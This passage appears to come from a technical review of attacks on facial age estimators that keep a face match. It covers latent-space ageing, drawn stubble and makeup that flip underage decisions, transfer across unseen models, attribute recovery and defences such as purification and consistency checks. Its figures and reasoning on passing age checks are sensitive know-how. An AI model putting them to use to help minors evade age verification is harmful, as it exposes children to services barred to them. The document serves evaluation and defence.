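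Alaluf and colleagues weaken the identity loss as the age change grows. Their system, SAM, uses a fixed encoder to find a latent vector for the photograph and trains a second encoder to compute the shift that the target age requires. StyleGAN2 then generates a face from the sum. An age estimator scores the result during training, and the identity loss is

$$w(\Delta)\,\big(1-\cos(R(x),R(y))\big),\qquad w(\Delta)=0.25\cos(\pi\Delta)+0.75$$

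where $R$ is the matcher's embedding function, $x$ the original photograph, $y$ the aged face and $\Delta$ the age change in years divided by 100. The weight is 1 for no change, 0.95 for 20 years and 0.75 for 50 years, and it can't fall below 0.5.

This concession is small. Whatever the age change, the loss is lowest at a similarity of 1, which real photographs taken decades apart don't reach. With a change of 50 years, a generated face with a similarity of 0.45, the average for the paper's real pairs, would still have a loss of 0.41.

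Alaluf and colleagues asked people to name celebrities in the aged images because they distrusted matchers across large age gaps. People named 89.6% correctly when the target age was 5, 91.1% at 30 and 86.7% at 65. An earlier method, HRFAE, did about as well at the two adult ages (90.1% and 88.9%), but it made only subtle changes to skin texture. A high recognition score can therefore mean that the software barely aged the face. The test also doesn't show whether a matcher would accept the images, since people may recognise a celebrity from hair or expression.

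### An age direction in StyleGAN2

Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, edit faces without training a generator. They convert 1,336 photographs from UTKFace, a dataset with age labels, into StyleGAN2 latent vectors of 512 numbers. Half the photographs show people under 18 and half show people over 25. A linear regression then predicts age from the latent vector $w$ as $b+\lambda\cdot w$, so predicted age rises fastest in the direction $\hat\lambda=\lambda/\|\lambda\|$. To change a face's age, they move its latent vector along that direction:

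$$w_1=w_0+s\hat\lambda$$

A positive $s$ makes the face look older and a negative $s$ makes it look younger. The same value of $s$ adds more years to some faces than to others, so the researchers generate faces at several values of $s$, estimate their ages with a separate network and fit a curve for each age group. Each group's curve gives the $s$ needed for a chosen age.

Nothing in this basic version protects identity. A second version multiplies each component of the step by a weight from a mask $\Phi$:

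$$w_1=w_0+\Phi\odot s\hat\lambda$$

In the main form of the mask, components that matter only to age get a weight of 1, those that matter to both age and identity get a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the rest get 0. Luevano and colleagues identify the relevant components with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that best separate groups. For identity, each of 994 people from the Color FERET dataset is a group, and for age, the analysis uses age groups. If a step would move an age-only component by 6 and a shared component by 8, then with $\beta=0.25$ the age-only component still moves by 6 and the shared component moves by 2.

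Unlike the projected step in a gradient attack, the mask is the same for every face and reduces whole components. It therefore takes little compute to apply, but it can block harmless movement and let some drift through.

A mask from principal component analysis, which ignores identity labels and keeps the components that vary most, worked almost as well as the best mask from discriminant analysis. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding unusual latent vectors rather than from knowing which components carry identity.

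### How far a face can age and still match

Luevano and colleagues tested the edits on 3,494 other UTKFace photographs. They compared each edited face with its original using two matchers, IResNet50 and EdgeFace-S (a small network for devices with limited computing power). The match thresholds came from IJB-C, a standard face-matching benchmark. For each age group, they looked for the range of estimated ages at which 75% of the edited faces still matched their originals.

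With EdgeFace-S and the basic version without a mask, children's faces could range from an apparent age of 2 to 30. The range was narrower with IResNet50. That matcher still accepted many years of ageing in children, many years of de-ageing in older people, and large changes in both directions in middle-aged people. It did not accept much further ageing of older faces or much de-ageing of children. The limit for children is partly because a ten-year-old can't look more than ten years younger.

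The masks allowed larger age changes at the same match rate, but the researchers compared them using only one matcher, EdgeFace-S. They also chose $\beta$ by how much age change it allowed, apparently on the test photographs, so the gain could be smaller on new faces or with another matcher.

A matcher's range depends on how quickly similarity falls as apparent age changes and on where the threshold lies. The table shows three hypothetical matchers, each of which starts at a similarity of 0.90 and loses a constant amount per year.

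| Matcher | Similarity lost per year | Threshold | Years until the score reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 30 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 20 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 20 |

Matcher B has a shorter range than matcher A because it is more sensitive to age, while matcher C has a shorter range than A because it is stricter about every kind of difference. The published ranges for IResNet50 and EdgeFace-S don't distinguish between these causes. A wider range isn't necessarily better, since a matcher that accepts many strangers will also accept heavily aged faces. Luevano and colleagues don't report the false match rate at their thresholds or test edited faces against other people's photographs.

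All of these ranges are also fairly generous, because at the edge of a range one person in four no longer matches. Comparing each face with its own original is the easier test, but it is the only option with UTKFace.

The measured age change is also biased. The age estimator gives a lower age for an unedited StyleGAN2 reconstruction of a face than for the original photograph. Because the study measures change from the person's recorded age, it probably overstates how much younger the edits make people look and understates how much older they make them look.

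### Whether the embedding should stay fixed

ArcFace similarity falls as real people age, so an aged face whose embedding hasn't moved is not a realistic prediction of the person's future embedding. In *DiverAge*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore penalise only drift beyond what real ageing would produce. They sorted photographs of the same people into eight age groups, from 0–5 to 71–100, and averaged the similarity for each pair of groups. In three face-recognition systems, similarity generally fell as the age gap grew and changed fastest in childhood.

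Let $Z_{ij}$ be the expected similarity between age groups $i$ and $j$, and $\hat S_{ij}$ the similarity between the generated faces for those groups. With $A$ groups, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{A(A-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(0,\ Z_{ij}-\hat S_{ij}\big)$$

If the expected similarity is 0.60, a generated pair at 0.65 adds nothing to the sum, and a pair at 0.50 adds 0.10. DiverAge applies the expected similarities while a diffusion model generates all the ages together, so it needs no extra training.

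Zou and colleagues scale the expected similarities so that two photographs from the same age group have an expected similarity of 1. Suppose real pairs average 0.70 within an age group and 0.42 across a 40-year gap. The expected value for the gap is then $0.42/0.70=0.60$, and the method penalises a generated pair at 0.50 even though it is more alike than the average real pair across that gap. This makes sense if the same-age average is only 0.70 because of differences in pose and lighting, which faces generated from one photograph largely lack. But a passport gate compares photographs that differ in pose and lighting, so a generated face that meets the scaled target could still fail there.

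Real ageing can also cause a matcher to fail. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared young children's first photographs with ones from later sessions over two years. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the MagFace matcher had a true match rate of only 47.55% at the first follow-up, when performance was best. Accuracy fell more sharply at later sessions. The low initial rate shows that matchers perform poorly on very young faces even over a short interval, so ageing explains only part of the failures.

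Whether drift in the face embedding counts as damage depends on the purpose. Someone predicting what a missing child looks like now should want the embedding to move as it would in life. Someone who wants to hide their age and still pass a face match needs a score above the threshold, even if real ageing would also have lowered it. For an attack on age, the drift caused by real ageing is most useful as a reference. Drift well beyond it suggests the edit has changed more than the signs of age.

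Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Face Time Traveller*, propose another way to remove the age gap from the measurement. They age a face from 40 to 60, return it to 40 and compare the result with the original. However, an attacker would submit the 60-year-old version, which could fail to match even if returning the face to 40 restored the embedding. Software that didn't change the face at all would get a perfect score, so the test is informative only alongside a measure of how much the face aged.

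### Drawn stubble and makeup at a threshold of 13

Two studies from 2026 tested simple cosmetic changes without using a generator trained to preserve identity or optimising against an age estimator. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, used software to overlay stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye makeup on photographs of children, leaving the rest of each image unchanged.

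They tested seven models on three datasets with a threshold of 13 years, the minimum age on several social networks. The flip rate is the share of correct underage decisions that changed to 13 or over after the alteration. The table averages each model's results over the three datasets.

| Model | Mean age error (years) | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
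| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| FairFace | 3.4 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All seven | | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The results for stubble average 20.8%, but they range from 0.2% for LLaVA-1.6 on the Adience dataset to 61.4% for MiVOLO on the FairFace dataset. (FairFace is the name of both a dataset and a model.) Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to robustness. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 have almost the same average error, but stubble flipped about eight times as many of ViT-Age's decisions as LLaVA-1.6's.

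The age estimators share some cues and differ in others. Stubble raised the average estimate of every model on every dataset, though in one case the rise was within the margin of error. Nobody tuned the overlay to any of the models, so the effect does not depend on the models having similar gradients. It requires only that they have all learned to associate facial hair with adulthood. Eye makeup raised MiVOLO's estimates by 0.6 to 1.5 years but lowered MetaCLIP2's by 0.8 to 1.8. An edit that works against one estimator can therefore make another more likely to refuse the same face.

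Flip rates count changes in only one direction, so they don't show such opposing effects. On UTKFace, the drawn moustache flipped 0.6% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, but it corrected enough wrong ones to raise the share of children the model classified as underage by 6.3 percentage points.

The effects also differed between groups of people. On the FairFace dataset, flip rates were higher for girls than for boys with all four alterations, and with eye makeup the rate for girls was twice the rate for boys. With stubble, the rates ranged from 13.9% for East Asian children to 24.0% for Indian children.

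In another test, an image generator added more realistic versions of the same features. Generated beards flipped 36.3% of decisions and raised age estimates by an average of 6.5 years, compared with 2.9 years for the drawn stubble. Realism may not explain all of the difference, because a generator that repaints part of a face can also change the face's shape or texture.

### Teaching the estimator to discount the cue

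Sarridis and colleagues also tried to repair the models. They left each model's network unchanged and trained a small new classifier on its features to separate underage from older faces. The training data included altered photographs of children, equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage examples.

With only 1%, BPA was the best of five training methods. It clusters the training images by their features and weights the clusters differently. On the FairFace dataset, it raised MiVOLO's accuracy on its worst type of alteration from 59.2% with ordinary training to 93.0%. After BPA training, stubble flipped 3.7% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training on the same images and 61.4% for the original model. BPA also had the highest worst-case accuracy for the other six models. The networks' features evidently contained enough information to tell a child with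 stubble from an adult, but the original models weren't using it well.

It's less clear that the repaired models would be good age checks. The test set contained only children, so a classifier that labelled everyone underage would have scored 100%. The study doesn't report how many people aged 13 or over the repaired models would wrongly refuse. The tests also used the same kinds of overlay as the training, so they give little evidence about real makeup, generated beards or cues missing from the training images.

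More altered examples didn't always help BPA. MiVOLO's worst-case accuracy rose to 96.9% at 5% and then fell to 92.3% at 10%, although the results at 10% varied a lot between training runs. With ordinary training, its accuracy rose steadily, reaching 81.4% at 10%.

### Simulated cosmetics at a threshold of 18

*Can a Teenager Fool an AI?* (Shen, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial image editor to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles to 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21. It tested five specialised age estimators and three general-purpose models that accept images. The conversion rate is the share of faces a model judged under 18 before the edit that it judged 18 or over afterwards. The table averages the published figures within each type of model.

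| Edit | Specialised: mean shift | Specialised: conversion rate | General-purpose: mean shift | General-purpose: conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | +4.3 years | 57% | +2.5 years | 31% |
| Grey hair | +0.9 | 20% | +4.1 | 28% |
| Makeup | −0.3 | 39% | +0.6 | 35% |
| Wrinkles | +1.1 | 26% | +2.0 | 26% |
| All four | +7.6 | 72% | +7.9 | 63% |

Here too the models rely on facial hair to different degrees, and grey hair affected the general-purpose models much more than the specialised ones. MiVOLO, the only estimator in both studies, had a conversion rate of 52% with a beard, close to its 55% flip rate with drawn stubble. The two rates come from different thresholds and age groups, so their similarity is partly coincidence.

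The makeup figures need more caution. Makeup converted more than a third of the faces while leaving the average estimate almost unchanged. Shen and colleagues conclude that it selectively pushes faces near the threshold over it, but random changes could produce much the same result. Suppose a model's estimates for 80 faces are spread evenly between 14 and 18, and an edit raises a random half of them by 3 years and lowers the other half by 3. The average stays the same, yet 30 of the 80 faces cross the threshold, a conversion rate of 37.5%. A control in which the editor regenerated the photograph without adding makeup would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

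The conversion rate also does not account for true age. If a model estimates a 19-year-old's age as 17 and the edit raises the estimate to 19, the correction counts as a successful attack. But the editor refused to alter some photographs, mostly of minors, so Shen and colleagues suggest that the true rate for minors could be higher.

### Identity preservation is assumed

Neither cosmetic study reports a face-matching result. The omission is reasonable for studies of whether cosmetic changes can fool an age estimator, but it means the 20.8% and the 7- to 8-year shifts are not results for an attack that keeps identity.

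The assumption that identity stays the same is more plausible for Sarridis and colleagues' overlays, which leave most of the face untouched. But stubble and lipstick cover the chin and mouth, which a matcher also uses. Shen and colleagues' image editor could change any part of the photograph. Their prompts for beards and grey hair included an instruction to preserve the rest of the face, but those for makeup and wrinkles did not, and they didn't use a matcher to check the results. They also cite earlier attacks that use optimised makeup to defeat face matchers, so makeup can affect identity matching.

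Both studies simulated the changes digitally, and neither named a commercial age-check service among the models it tested. Real cosmetics under changing light could affect an age estimator and a face matcher differently. Some of the datasets Shen and colleagues used, including MORPH and FG-NET, contain several photographs of the same person, so researchers could compare an edited face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person and report the true match rate beside the age shift.

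## Whether the constraint holds on models it was not built with

Someone who uploads an altered photograph rarely knows which age estimator or face matcher will process it. The change in estimated age must therefore carry over to an unseen estimator, and the face must still match on an unseen matcher. Let $a_u$ be the gradient of the unseen estimator's age and $J_u$ the Jacobian of the unseen matcher. To first order, the attacker needs $a_u\cdot\delta$ to be large and $\|J_u\delta\|$ to be small, but cannot compute either quantity.

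A perturbation that transfers badly affects unseen models much as random noise would, so it tends to leave both the age estimate and the identity match unchanged. A high match rate on an unseen matcher is therefore informative only if the same photographs also changed an unseen estimator's age estimate.

### Two estimators and two matchers

The two-pixel example can now include all four models. The attacked estimator has gradient $(3,4)$, and the unseen estimator has gradient $(4,3)$. Matcher A has derivative $(1,0)$, and matcher B has derivative $(0.8,0.6)$.

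| What the attacker constrains | Step | Years added, attacked estimator | Years added, unseen estimator | Drift, matcher A | Drift, matcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 4.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| A, to zero drift | (0, 1) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, to zero drift | (−0.60, 0.80) | 1.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A and B, to 0.28 each | (−0.28, 0.84) | 2.52 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

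Constraining only matcher A partly reduces matcher B's drift, from 0.96 to 0.60. It also reduces the gain by 37.5% on the unseen estimator and by 20% on the attacked one. The loss is larger on the unseen estimator because it relies more on the pixel value that the constraint holds fixed.

B's drift also falls by 37.5%. An unconstrained perturbation 37.5% smaller would have produced the same 3-year shift and the same drift of 0.60 on the two unseen models, so the constraint had no added benefit for that pair. The example is extreme because matcher B and the unseen estimator respond to exactly the same direction, and no perturbation can affect one without the other. But it shows that lower drift on an unseen matcher does not by itself prove that a constraint carried over.

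No attack can hold both embeddings fixed here. Keeping matcher A's embedding fixed rules out any change to the first pixel value, and keeping matcher B's fixed then rules out any change to the second. If each embedding is allowed to drift by up to 0.28, the attack keeps about half of its original gain on the attacked estimator.

Images give the attacker far more directions to work with. A matcher with a 512-number embedding blocks at most 512 independent directions, so ten such matchers block at most 5,120 of the 37,632 in a 112 by 112 pixel colour image. If an age gradient pointed in a random direction, it would keep about 93% of its length after the attacker removed the blocked part. A real age gradient would probably keep less, because age estimators and matchers use some of the same patterns.

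### What constraining several matchers costs

Adding matchers to the constraint helps with an unseen one only if they have something in common with it. Suppose that each matcher has one gradient of length 1, with half of its squared length along a direction that all matchers share and the rest peculiar to that matcher. Suppose also that a fifth of the squared length of the age gradient lies along the shared direction, and that no matcher responds to the rest. If the attacker projects out $m$ matchers, $1/(m+1)$ of the squared length of the shared direction survives, and the attack keeps this fraction of its age gain:

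$$\sqrt{0.8+\frac{0.2}{m+1}}$$

| Matchers constrained | Age gain kept | Drift on an unseen matcher, per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 9 | 91% | 0.03 |

In this model, constraining four matchers removes over three quarters of the drift on an unseen matcher and reduces the age gain by 8%. Constraining more matchers adds little. These numbers depend entirely on the assumed overlaps, which nobody seems to have measured for real age estimators and matchers. The constraint would not protect an unseen matcher that shared nothing with the constrained ones. If the constrained matchers are near-copies of each other, the direction they share may be specific to their family.

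When the constraint is a penalty, each matcher adds one backward pass to every step, so an attack on one estimator with eight matchers computes nine gradients per step where an unconstrained attack computes one. With a hard limit on all eight, the strictest matcher determines how much the attack can change a face, so one matcher that is sensitive to a particular face can prevent most of the age gain on that face.

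### A test that would settle it

Mirjalili and colleagues apply "unseen" to data as well as models. This makes sense because a matcher trained on photographs like the surrogate's may share many of its weaknesses, even if the architecture is new. The semi-adversarial networks come closest to this standard because their test models included commercial matchers. Guo and colleagues tested each SMTA² perturbation only on the network that produced it, and the abstract of FAIC-Attack does not name a matcher.

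A sound test would hold out several estimators and several matchers, and would not use them to choose settings. If the attacker tries twenty penalty weights and reports the one that does best on the held-out matcher, the attack has been tuned on that matcher. *TEMPER*, whose method removes gender or ethnicity from stored embeddings, acknowledges a version of this problem. It uses the test data to select the best settings for every method it compares, which favours methods with more settings to choose from.

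The match test described at the start uses a different, unaltered photograph of each person and a threshold fixed at a stated false match rate. Setting that threshold requires many pairs of photographs of different people. On one of the datasets in *TEMPER*, only 12 such pairs determine the threshold at a false match rate of 0.1%, and about one would determine it at 0.01%, so *TEMPER* reports no rate below 0.1% for that dataset.

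The test should also include two controls: random noise of the same size, and an unconstrained attack weakened until it adds the same number of years on the unseen estimator. The second control shows whether the constraint achieved more than a smaller perturbation would.

Finally, the tester has to count successes photograph by photograph. Suppose an attack fools an unseen estimator on 80% of 1,000 photographs, and 95% of them still match. The attack on age fails on 200 photographs and the match fails on 50. If all 50 are among the 200, the attack meets both demands on 800 photographs. If none are, it does so on only 750. In general, with success rates $p$ and $q$,

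$$\max(0,\ p+q-1)\ \le\ \text{joint success}\ \le\ \min(p,q)$$

so two rates of 80% and 95% imply joint success of 75% to 80%. The range widens quickly as the rates fall. With 60% and 70%, it runs from 30% to 60%. Requiring the photograph to match on three matchers, each with a 95% match rate, lowers the bottom of the original range from 75% to 65%.

The lower end of the range is often more realistic. Photographs whose estimated age changed a lot probably tend to be those whose embeddings changed a lot too, so the attacks that fail to preserve identity would mostly be ones that succeed in changing age. Published studies usually report the two rates separately, and if the rates come from different sets of photographs, even these bounds don't apply.

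No standard requires such a test. Biometric Update reports that the international standard on age assurance has one published part, a general framework, and that the parts on technical approaches and on analysis are still drafts.

### Getting the hidden attribute back

An attack can fool every estimator in a fixed set but leave the person's age readable in the photograph. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to keep their age private, though it matters little to a teenager who needs to pass one check. An observer who suspects an alteration can retrain a classifier, try to restore the image, or compare it with other faces. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues therefore proposed evaluation protocols in which the observer knows the protection method and adapts to it. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows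 how it works.

In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) tried to restore suppressed attributes in altered photographs from LFW, MUCT and Adience (a set of everyday photographs). They recovered "a considerable amount" of the suppressed information from every protection method, though the methods differed significantly. One way to restore an image is to shrink it, which averages away fine perturbations, and then enlarge it with a super-resolution network that fills in plausible detail.

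Comparing faces can reveal gender even when an ordinary classifier fails to. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) exploits the fact that face matchers score two strangers as more similar if they are the same gender. An observer intercepts a protected embedding, then runs photographs of people whose gender is known through the same protection method. The observer finds the ten or so men and the ten or so women whose embeddings are most similar to the intercepted one, and picks the gender with the higher average similarity. The observer has to be able to run the protection method but doesn't need to understand it.

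They tested two methods that protect embeddings. PFRNet separates gender from identity with an autoencoder, and PE-MIU cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them. The table averages two tests. In the first, LFW is the observer's collection and Adience is the target, and in the second the two are swapped.

| Method | Best classifier, unprotected | Weakest classifier, protected | Best classifier, protected | Comparing embeddings |
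|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 94% | 65% | 78% | 82% |
| PE-MIU | 94% | 52% | 64% | 90% |

Across all the dataset pairings, comparison identified gender correctly 79.5% of the time for PFRNet and about 89% for PE-MIU. The paper contrasts these results with 65% and 52% from the weakest classifier, a choice that exaggerates the attack's advantage on PFRNet. A better classifier already recovered most of the gender information PFRNet was hiding, and in one pairing it beat comparison by 86% to 72%. The result for PE-MIU is more striking. It arises because the system has to realign the shuffled blocks whenever it compares two faces, so an observer who compares faces gets the realignment without extra work.

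Osorio-Roig and colleagues state that their attack also applies to altered images and, in theory, to age, but they tested neither. Age can be recovered even more simply from a photograph altered under an identity constraint. If the constraint leaves a matcher's embedding unchanged, anyone with that matcher can train an age classifier on embeddings of ordinary faces and apply it to the altered photograph's embedding. The classifier will give the same result as it would for the original photograph. A more effective constraint preserves more of what the embedding reveals about age.

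*TEMPER* turns the conflict between identity and privacy into a short proof. Let $R$ be the protected embedding, $Y$ the person's identity and $C$ the attribute. If $R$ determines $Y$, and $Y$ determines $C$, then no uncertainty about the attribute remains:

$$H(C\mid R)=0$$

Hiding the attribute completely would instead require $H(C\mid R)=H(C)$, which is above zero whenever the attribute varies, so it must reduce matching accuracy. The proof covers gender and ethnicity as datasets record them, with one label per person. It doesn't cover apparent age, which differs between photographs of the same person at 15 and at 40. In principle, a matcher could recognise someone perfectly from an embedding that revealed nothing about their age in the photograph, but the matchers in use don't completely separate identity from age.

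### Replies to the recovery studies

One response is to remove the attribute more thoroughly and test the removal with stronger classifiers. During training, *TEMPER* reduces an embedding to fewer numbers while making an auxiliary classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute. A second term in the training loss keeps embeddings of the same person's photographs about as similar as they were before.

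An early variant shows why the test needs a new classifier. The variant's own auxiliary classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, close to chance, but a classifier trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. The choice of classifier can matter even more. After LEACE, an established method that removes everything a linear classifier could use, the study's linear classifier scored 48.0%, while a neural network scored 96.0%, the same as without protection.

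With the final method, the strongest of four types of newly trained classifier predicted gender with at most 52.5% accuracy. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the true match rate was 82.4%, compared with 97.6% for unprotected embeddings and 76.7% for the best earlier method at the same level of privacy. The protection makes matching much less reliable, raising the share of same-person pairs that the matcher rejects from 2.4% to 17.6%.

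Much of the protection comes from storing less. Keeping only the 22 principal components with the most variance, without using gender labels, lowered gender prediction accuracy from 96.0% to 58.4%, with a true match rate of 82.3%. The protection was weaker against observers with more suitable training data. When observers trained on faces from the test datasets, they predicted ethnicity with 28.7% and 30.0% accuracy under the two best settings, compared with 25% for guessing. Under another setting, their accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

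Another response is to protect the embedding with a secret key. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, first remove the components most informative about sex, age and ethnicity, then scramble the rest with a different key for each user. Even if a thief obtains the keys, the removal makes attribute predictions less accurate than they would be with scrambling alone, without affecting recognition. Osorio-Roig and colleagues point out that their attack fails against encryption that allows comparison without decryption, as long as the private key stays secret, because the observer never sees a similarity score.

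An attacker can also rebuild face images from embeddings that are protected without encryption. *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023) did this for embeddings meant to hide gender or skin colour, with an accuracy of up to about 98% depending on the complexity of the protection. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) regenerated faces from protected templates, and attributes such as age and gender were still visible in those faces.

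None of these replies helps someone who controls only a photograph. *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (Rot, Križaj and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to generate realistic faces with obscured gender, because earlier methods often reduced image quality too much for uses where people inspect the pictures. Peter Rot told Computer Vision News (2024) that this approach is limited because gender cues are spread over the whole face, and changing all of them can leave an image with no identity information. Signs of age are also spread widely, across the skin, the hair and the shape of the face.

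### Compression and purification

Most websites resize and compress uploaded photographs, and an operator can add purification, which removes perturbations from an image before it reaches a model. Either can undo the change in age. Partial removal can also break the identity constraint, because the attacker balanced the pixel changes against each other and the processing doesn't preserve that balance.

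The step $(-0.6,0.8)$ from the earlier table adds 1.4 years on the attacked estimator and leaves matcher B's embedding fixed. If resizing replaced both pixel changes with their average, 0.1, the gain would fall to 0.7 years and B's drift would rise from zero to 0.14. Processing that removed the changes completely would not affect identity, since it would restore the original photograph. An attacker who knows the processing can simulate it at every step and constrain drift both before and after it, but every extra condition leaves less room for the change in age.

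Recent evidence is discouraging for attackers who rely on faint perturbations. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that pixel-level perturbations meant to protect portraits hold up poorly under common image transformations. They also built a purification method that removes such perturbations with little computation. But purification can fail. Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, found that adversarial images can survive super-resolution and make it produce poor-quality pictures that are hard to classify. That may be enough for someone who wants to confuse a classifier, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to be recognised, because a matcher may also reject the poor-quality picture.

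Visible changes are harder to remove by processing the image. Most of Jia and Cao's logo attacks survived such processing, and there is no obvious reason why a super-resolution network would remove drawn stubble or makeup.

### Adversarial training of one model or both

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small perturbations, so its effect on the attack depends on whether the age estimator or the identity matcher is trained this way. Training the estimator makes the identity constraint harder to keep, because the attacker needs a larger perturbation. If training halves the length of the age gradient, the same change in age takes a perturbation twice as large, which doubles the identity drift of an unconstrained attack. With a projected constraint, the remaining drift comes from the curvature of the matcher and grows roughly with the square of the perturbation, so it would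 about quadruple.

Hardening the matcher has the opposite effect, because a matcher that barely responds to small perturbations will keep accepting the photograph while the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on age. An operator who hardens only the matcher, perhaps to stop impersonation, could therefore make it easier to attack age while preserving the match. This follows from the first-order formulas but still needs to be tested experimentally.

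The closest evidence comes from street scenes, where Guo and colleagues' constrained attack still did substantial damage to an adversarially trained network.

### Checking one output against another

An attack that changes the estimated age and leaves everything else alone creates a contradiction that a system can look for. One check compares the estimate with the account holder's recorded age. Without that record, a system with a face matcher could use a second age estimator trained on the matcher's embeddings. If the attack has left the embedding nearly unchanged, the second estimate stays near the original while the attacked estimator's output rises.

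How well this works depends on how much the two estimates differ for honest users. Suppose both estimators have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 years, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5.7. If the system flags faces whose main estimate is more than 10 years above the other, it wrongly flags about 4% of honest users. It catches 96% of attacks that add 20 years but only 36% of those that add 8, the shift needed at a Challenge-25 check. Real estimators probably make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap for honest users and improve the check.

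An attacker who knows about the check can try to move both estimates together. But the second estimate changes only if the embedding does, and that uses up some of the drift the match allows. An attack that also has to keep outputs consistent can be weaker, as the study of consistency between tasks found for other networks.

Another check is to shrink and restore a photograph. If a classifier then changes its answer, someone has probably altered the photograph. With gender classifiers, this check has very reliably detected photographs altered by Chhabra and colleagues' attack and by FlowSAN on LFW and MUCT. It was less reliable on Adience, partly because restoring a blurred or noisy photograph can change the classifier's answer even if the photograph is unaltered.

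Those two attacks were designed to keep identity, but the tests concerned gender. There appears to be no published test of compression, purification, adversarial training or consistency checks against a perturbation that changes estimated age under an identity constraint. Such a test would need to report both the estimated age and the match rate after the defence, because a defence that restores the correct age but makes the matcher reject the photograph would also turn away people with unaltered photographs.
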